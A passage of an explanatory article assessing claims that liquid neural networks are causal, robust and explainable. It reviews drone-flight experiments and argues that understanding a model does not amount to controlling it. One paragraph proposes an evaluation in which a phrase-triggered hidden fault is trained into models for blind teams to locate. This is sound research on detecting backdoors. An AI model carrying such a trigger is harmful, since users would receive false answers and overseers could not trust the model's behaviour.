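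Vorbach and colleagues also call the long short-term memory network (LSTM) non-causal, while conceding that its gates might count as implicit interventions. They offer no proof about the LSTM, on the grounds that it has no direct relation to dynamic causal models. The lack of a proof doesn't show that an LSTM misses the causes in its data. Rus's "provably causal" is too strong, because the proof for liquid networks establishes the form of an equation and not what a trained network has learned.

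The best reply comes from the team's next drone paper, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023). Chahine, Hasani and colleagues write that their main motivation was "not causality in the abstract" but whether a network understands its task. Traditional causal methods need a known task structure or a small number of variables, and camera images provide neither. The researchers therefore changed the surroundings and checked whether the drone could still do its task. On this view, the liquid form is a bias that makes training more likely to pick out the target than the background, which is a reasonable hypothesis that experiments can test.

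### Simulated flights

Vorbach and colleagues trained networks to fly a simulated drone through a redwood forest and a neighbourhood. The networks saw only camera images and learned by copying an automatic path planner's flights, all in clear weather. The tasks were to reach a red cube less than 25 metres away, chase a moving target, and "hike" along a series of markers. The researchers compared a neural circuit policy (NCP), built from LTC neurons, with an LSTM, a purely convolutional network and two other continuous-time designs, ODE-RNN and CT-GRU. All had similar numbers of parameters.

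The recurrent networks mostly had similar errors on recorded flights. They differed far more when they flew the drone themselves, because each mistake changes what the camera records next. The table gives the percentage of successful flights out of 50 for some of the conditions.

| Task and weather | NCP | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, clear | 48 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 36 |
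| Fixed target, light rain | 52 | 22 | 18 | 60 | 32 |
| Fixed target, heavy rain | 60 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| Moving target, clear | 78 | 66 | 52 | 38 | 50 |
| Moving target, fog | 52 | 62 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Moving target, heavy rain | 54 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 28 |
| Hiking, clear | 30 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The heavy-rain flights to a fixed target come closest to Hasani's example, and they strongly favour the liquid network. Its lead with a moving target in heavy rain is small enough to be due to chance, and so is its improvement from 48 per cent in clear weather to 60 per cent in heavy rain, which would otherwise be hard to explain. The liquid network also did clearly better at hiking, succeeding in 15 of 50 attempts, while no other network succeeded more than twice. But it still failed on 70 per cent of the hikes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned the true structure of the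 task.

### Real flights

Chahine and colleagues moved the test outdoors. A pilot flew a quadcopter towards five targets in the woods in summer, autumn and winter, and the networks learned from the recordings. The researchers varied the images' brightness, contrast and colour, added noise, and simulated approaches by zooming in on still pictures. They also used an automatic search to choose each design's training settings, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the 2020 driving study.

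In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone held a position within 2 metres of the chair and kept it centred for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each place. The networks had no further training between places, so the experiment measures performance under distribution shift and involves no continual learning.

| Success rate (%) | Training woods | Other woods | Urban lawn | Urban patio |
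|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patio was the hardest place, because other chairs, some of them red, stood near the target. The closed-form network (CfC) beat the LSTM there by 40 points, far more than chance would explain. This is the best evidence for the robustness of liquid networks, although the comparison did not include a transformer.

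Results on the lawn were more mixed. The LSTM reached the chair on 25 of 40 flights and the NCP on 23. Science News Explores reported that the new surroundings "tripped up each typical ANN" (artificial neural network), and quoted Hasani as saying at EmTech Digital that the other networks "didn't understand what the task was." Neither description fits the LSTM, which did slightly better on the lawn than the NCP, one of the two liquid networks.

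These results also weaken the causal explanation. The 2021 proof concerns the LTC equation, which the NCP uses. The CfC departs from that equation, yet it was more robust than the NCP in both urban settings. Something in the liquid designs seems to help, but the flights don't show that the reason is the form of a dynamic causal model.

The liquid networks also did well in several harder tests. From 20 metres, twice the usual training distance, the CfC reached the chair on 9 of 10 flights, the NCP on 5, the ODE-RNN on 1 and the others on none. From 30 metres, the CfC reached it on 2 flights and the NCP on 1. On a course of three chairs with decoys, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM 6. A separate program helped the networks on this course by detecting each arrival and lifting the drone so that the next chair could come into view.

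Both drone papers also use attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the convolutional network. (Attention means something different in a transformer.) The liquid networks' maps centred on the target more consistently, and Hasani presented this at the seminar as a sign that the networks had captured the causal structure. But Chahine and colleagues describe flights in which the LSTM's camera network picked out the chair and the drone still went off course. A map can show that a network has found the right object without showing that the object controls the steering. Moving the chair and watching where the drone goes is a more direct test.

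### Later tests

In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks entirely in a photorealistic indoor simulation and then flew a real drone outdoors, where it completed courses with several targets. Their networks had 34 liquid neurons, and the comparison LSTM was about 25 times as large. The study extends the earlier findings to a new kind of shift, but Hasani and Rus co-wrote it, so it is not an independent replication.

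Thu and colleagues ran independent tests, though without drones. The CfC's advantage on digits with missing data gives some support for robustness. It doesn't test the causal claim, because a network can recognise a damaged digit without separating a cause from a coincidence.

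## Explainability and the promise of control

The drone flights tested whether liquid networks do the right thing in unfamiliar places. Hasani has also said that their designers can find out why they do it, and that this makes AI safer. He made the case in his four-minute film for TED and in a conversation that followed it on a TED podcast. The argument has five steps:

1. Today's leading AI systems are black boxes, which makes them hard to regulate.
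2. Liquid networks rest on mathematics that their designers understand.
3. The designers can therefore find out which part of a network is responsible for what.
4. They keep this ability as the networks grow into very intelligent systems.
5. Because they understand the system, they also control it: "You can never let it go rogue."

Hasani said doomsday fears come from scaling a technology that people don't understand, and that he wanted to calm people down. When the host asked whether we could stop panicking, he said we could, a little.

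The first step has wide support, but the later ones are harder to defend. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* reports that the people who build modern AI are uneasy about how little they can see inside it.

### The white box and the autopilot

Hasani gave more detail in March 2025 on Info-Tech Research Group's podcast, Digital Disruption. He said that the mathematics of his company's liquid foundation models (LFMs) draws on control theory, the branch of engineering for keeping a machine close to a desired state. According to Hasani, engineers can pause training at any moment, examine each layer as if it were a controller, and redirect the model's behaviour, and after training they can trace a mistake to its cause. With a transformer, he said, researchers have to open up the finished model and hope to make sense of individual neurons.

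Developers of any large model can pause training, save a copy and read every number inside it. The white-box claim depends on whether they can use control theory to interpret those numbers.

His example of control theory at work was an aircraft's autopilot. A very simple one could hold altitude with the rule

dh/dt = k (H − h)

where h is the altitude, H is the target and k is a number that the engineers choose. If k is 0.1 per second and the aircraft is 100 metres too low, the autopilot commands a climb of 10 metres a second. The gap shrinks to 37 metres after 10 seconds and to 5 metres after 30. As long as the aircraft follows the commands, engineers can prove before any flight that the gap closes for every positive k. Real autopilots are more complicated, but their engineers still specify the control rules and know what each quantity stands for.

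Engineers choose the form of a liquid network's equation, and training finds the numbers that turn it into a rule for steering. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a commentary on AI policy, describes neural networks as "not so much designed as they are grown".

Liquid networks do have one guarantee of the kind control engineers value. The 2020 proof that a neuron's state stays within fixed limits rules out a runaway signal inside the network. Unlike the autopilot's proof, which covers the aircraft's altitude, this one covers only the neuron's internal state, so a network can satisfy it and still steer a vehicle off the road.

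### What the equation leaves out

Zewe gives the example of a network that uses the bushes beside the road to keep a car in its lane. The liquid neuron described earlier settles at 0.8A when f is 4 per second and decays to zero when f is 0. Suppose that f is 4 only when a certain feature appears in the image.

Training ties f to the edge of the road in one network and to the bushes in another. If every training road has both, the two neurons behave identically on those roads. On a road without bushes, the first neuron still settles at 0.8A, while the second decays to zero and the car loses its steering signal. The same equation describes both neurons, so an engineer can't tell them apart by studying it.

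In this small example, a reader could find the answer in the parameters because each input has a name. But the 19 neurons of the driving network receive 32 unlabelled features, which the camera network learned during training. The neurons' equations also depend on each other, as Quanta Magazine (2023) explained, so nobody can work out what one neuron will do without considering the rest.

Transformers have a known equation too. Their designers can write the attention operation in one line:

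softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text, d is a fixed size, and softmax turns scores into proportions. But nobody fully understands what billions of trained parameters make this formula do. Step 2 of Hasani's argument is therefore true of both kinds of network, and step 3 doesn't follow from it.

Geoff Nielson, the host of Digital Disruption, compared the white box to the worm's transparent body. The comparison shows the limits of transparency. Decades after biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, they were still working out how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

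### Attention maps

The researchers have also examined what small networks learned in training. At MIT, they used attention maps to see which parts of the road scene the driving network responded to most strongly.

VisualBackProp, a common procedure for making such maps, starts at the last layer of the camera network and averages the outputs of that layer's filters into one coarse grid. It then enlarges the grid and multiplies it by the average from the layer before, repeating these two steps until it reaches the original image. A patch stays bright only if every layer responds to it. For example, if two layers respond to the road's edge with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the edge scores 0.72, while a bush with responses of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09.

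According to Zewe, the liquid driving network stayed focused on the road's horizon and borders, while other networks sometimes focused elsewhere. Hasani called this "a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it." The observation is still useful evidence, because the researchers would have seen a sign of a problem if the attention map had highlighted the bushes.

However, VisualBackProp never passes through the 19 liquid neurons, so its map shows only what happens in the conventional part of the system. If someone replaced the liquid neurons' parameters with random numbers, the map would look the same even though the car would drive off the road.

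### Decision trees

Daniela Rus described a method that does deal with the liquid neurons. She told AI2050 that her team can turn the 19-neuron model's output into a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In a simple tree, the first question might be whether the car is left of the lane's centre and, if it is, the next might be whether it is still drifting left. If both answers were yes, the car would turn firmly to the right.

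The usual way to build such a tree is to run the network in many situations, record its outputs, and have an algorithm find the questions that best reproduce them. The tree is much easier to check than a list of parameters. An inspector might notice, for example, that it never uses the car's speed.

But the tree only approximates the network. If it matches the network's output on 99 per cent of camera frames, at 30 frames a second it differs about 1,080 times an hour, and those may be the unusual moments that matter most. A tree that uses only the current frame also leaves out the network's memory of earlier ones.

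A decision tree also becomes harder to follow as it grows, because each added level of questions can double the number of paths through it. Five levels give at most 32 paths, which a person can read through, but 20 levels can give more than a million. The questions must also be about things that people can name. A tree that splits on whether feature 17 of the camera network exceeds 0.4 could be accurate without explaining much.

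Engineers could avoid the mismatch by using the tree instead of the network as the controller. The explanation would then be exact, but the car might drive worse.

### The case for small controllers

Rus's version of the claim is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require anyone to understand a superintelligent machine. She wants machine learning that is "auditable and certifiable", especially for control systems whose failure could hurt someone. A lane-keeping controller, for example, has a defined task, a narrow range of possible actions and a clear measure of failure.

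A small network is much easier to examine. Engineers could choose which of 19 neurons to leave switched on in 524,288 ways, and a computer could replay the same recorded drive with every combination. A network of a million neurons has about 500 billion possible pairs of neurons alone. Engineers could also log the state of all 19 neurons throughout a drive and reproduce a fault exactly.

In the LessWrong forum thread *Have you heard about MIT's liquid neural networks?*, one commenter argued that having fewer neurons doesn't necessarily make a network easier to interpret if those neurons do a more complex job. Another brought up superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. If one neuron responds to both bends and shadows, its activity alone doesn't show which one the network has detected.

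The objection is sound, but it matters less for a task that involves only a few quantities. It also suggests that the advantage comes from the narrow task and the small network rather than the liquid equation. A third commenter asked how the system would compare with a small, ordinary recurrent network. That is the right comparison for explainability, since engineers could switch off its neurons just as easily.

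The camera network contains nearly all of the driving system's parameters, which limits what an audit of the system can establish. Small liquid controllers are better candidates for certification when their sensors supply quantities that already have a meaning, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle.

### Billions of parameters

Hasani has blamed the opacity of other AI systems on their billions of parameters. The same reasoning applies to his company's own models, one of which has 24 billion. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a billion parameters in an LFM means the same as a billion in any GPT.

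A large network may still be a white box. Bryon Aragam, a statistician quoted by Chicago Booth, says that developers can build the biggest network they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning." But they would have to make interpretability a design goal. Hasani said that the automated search that produced LFM2 optimised memory use, speed and quality, and put aside human preferences about architecture, "even our own biases". LFM2 has no differential equation, so the original reason for calling liquid networks white boxes doesn't apply to it.

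Control theory does apply to one part of an LFM, the gated short convolution. This is a standard filter when its gates are held fixed, although in practice they change with every token. If the filter's three weights are all one third, it averages three neighbouring tokens. If they are 1, −1 and 0, it calculates the change from one token to the next. An engineer can work out what either filter does to any signal, but not what the signal represents.

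The filters also contain very few of the model's parameters. In a layer with 2,000 channels and three weights per channel, the filters have 6,000 weights, while a full matrix that computes one of the gates has 4 million.

Hasani's more recent description of intelligence is hard to reconcile with the white box. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called intelligence "an emergent property". He said that transformers and his own company's architectures had acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, as a by-product of training to predict the next token. If important abilities emerge this way, developers have to investigate them after training, which is the approach he had contrasted with his own on Digital Disruption.

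Researchers could test the claim that LFMs are white boxes by training the same hidden fault, such as a false answer triggered by a particular phrase, into an LFM and a transformer of equal size. They could then give both models to teams who don't know what the fault is. If the claim is right, the teams should find the cause of the fault in the LFM sooner and more often.

### Why understanding is not control

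Even a complete explanation of a system's behaviour would not establish that people can control it. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere and can often explain how a storm formed, but they can't steer it. Control also requires a way to intervene and enough time to use it. A car at 30 kilometres an hour travels more than 8 metres in a second, so a root-cause analysis comes too late to prevent the crash it explains, though it helps to prevent later ones.

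It also matters who controls the AI. Hasani said on Digital Disruption that people want AI to be "100% controlled by us", and that only a white box makes this possible. Yet his company publishes the parameters of many LFMs. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and the company can't recall it. Running a model on a private device gives the device's owner more control and the model's designers less. Understanding the original model would not let the designers stop someone else from making a dangerous version.

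People can also control systems they don't fully understand. For example, a company can refuse an AI agent access to its bank account or require a person to approve each payment. Better understanding would make such limits easier to choose and could reveal a danger before anyone deployed the system. These benefits are a good reason to value explainability, but they fall well short of guaranteeing that a system can never go rogue.

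### How the claims spread

In 2021, well before the film, Rus introduced Hasani's MIT seminar, recorded by CBMM, by calling the models "much more explainable" than deep neural networks. When the company launched, Hasani told TechCrunch that its models were "explainable" and that the safety of large AI models was "of paramount importance". MIT News reproduced the passage.

Some reports stated this as fact. McKay wrote in *MIT Spinoff Plans to Build New Generation of AI Models* that liquid networks "are more efficient, adaptable, and interpretable than traditional AI models." Schmidt Sciences, which funds Rus through a fellowship, called them "safer" when it announced its awards. Wired was more careful. According to an MIT News summary, it wrote that the company's new model had "the potential" to be more transparent.

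BBC Science Focus' *This tiny worm's brain could transform artificial intelligence. Here's how* promised "more transparent AI" in December 2025. The outside expert it quoted, Peter Bentley of University College London, discussed energy use, continued learning and the kinds of data that suit the networks, but not transparency. The equations behind liquid networks always give the same output for the same starting state and inputs. The article wrongly says that the networks behave "probabilistically" and may answer the same input differently each time, which would make them harder to audit.

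The LessWrong discussion was more divided. One commenter saw "more salesmanship" than explanation in a video about the work, but had only skimmed it and invited correction. Another thought that reliable performance in new conditions would be "a huge deal for alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That hope depends on robustness, so it would apply even if no one could interpret the network.

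The company's emphasis has changed. On the *Entrepreneurship* page of his personal website, co-founder Alexander Amini describes its mission as building AI that is "capable, efficient, highly aligned, and trustworthy." In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, Hasani offers businesses "a lot more control, certainty, and reliability", citing mainly the models' cost, speed and ability to run offline. In a long conversation with The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026, he described the mission as efficient general-purpose AI at every scale and did not mention white boxes or explainability.
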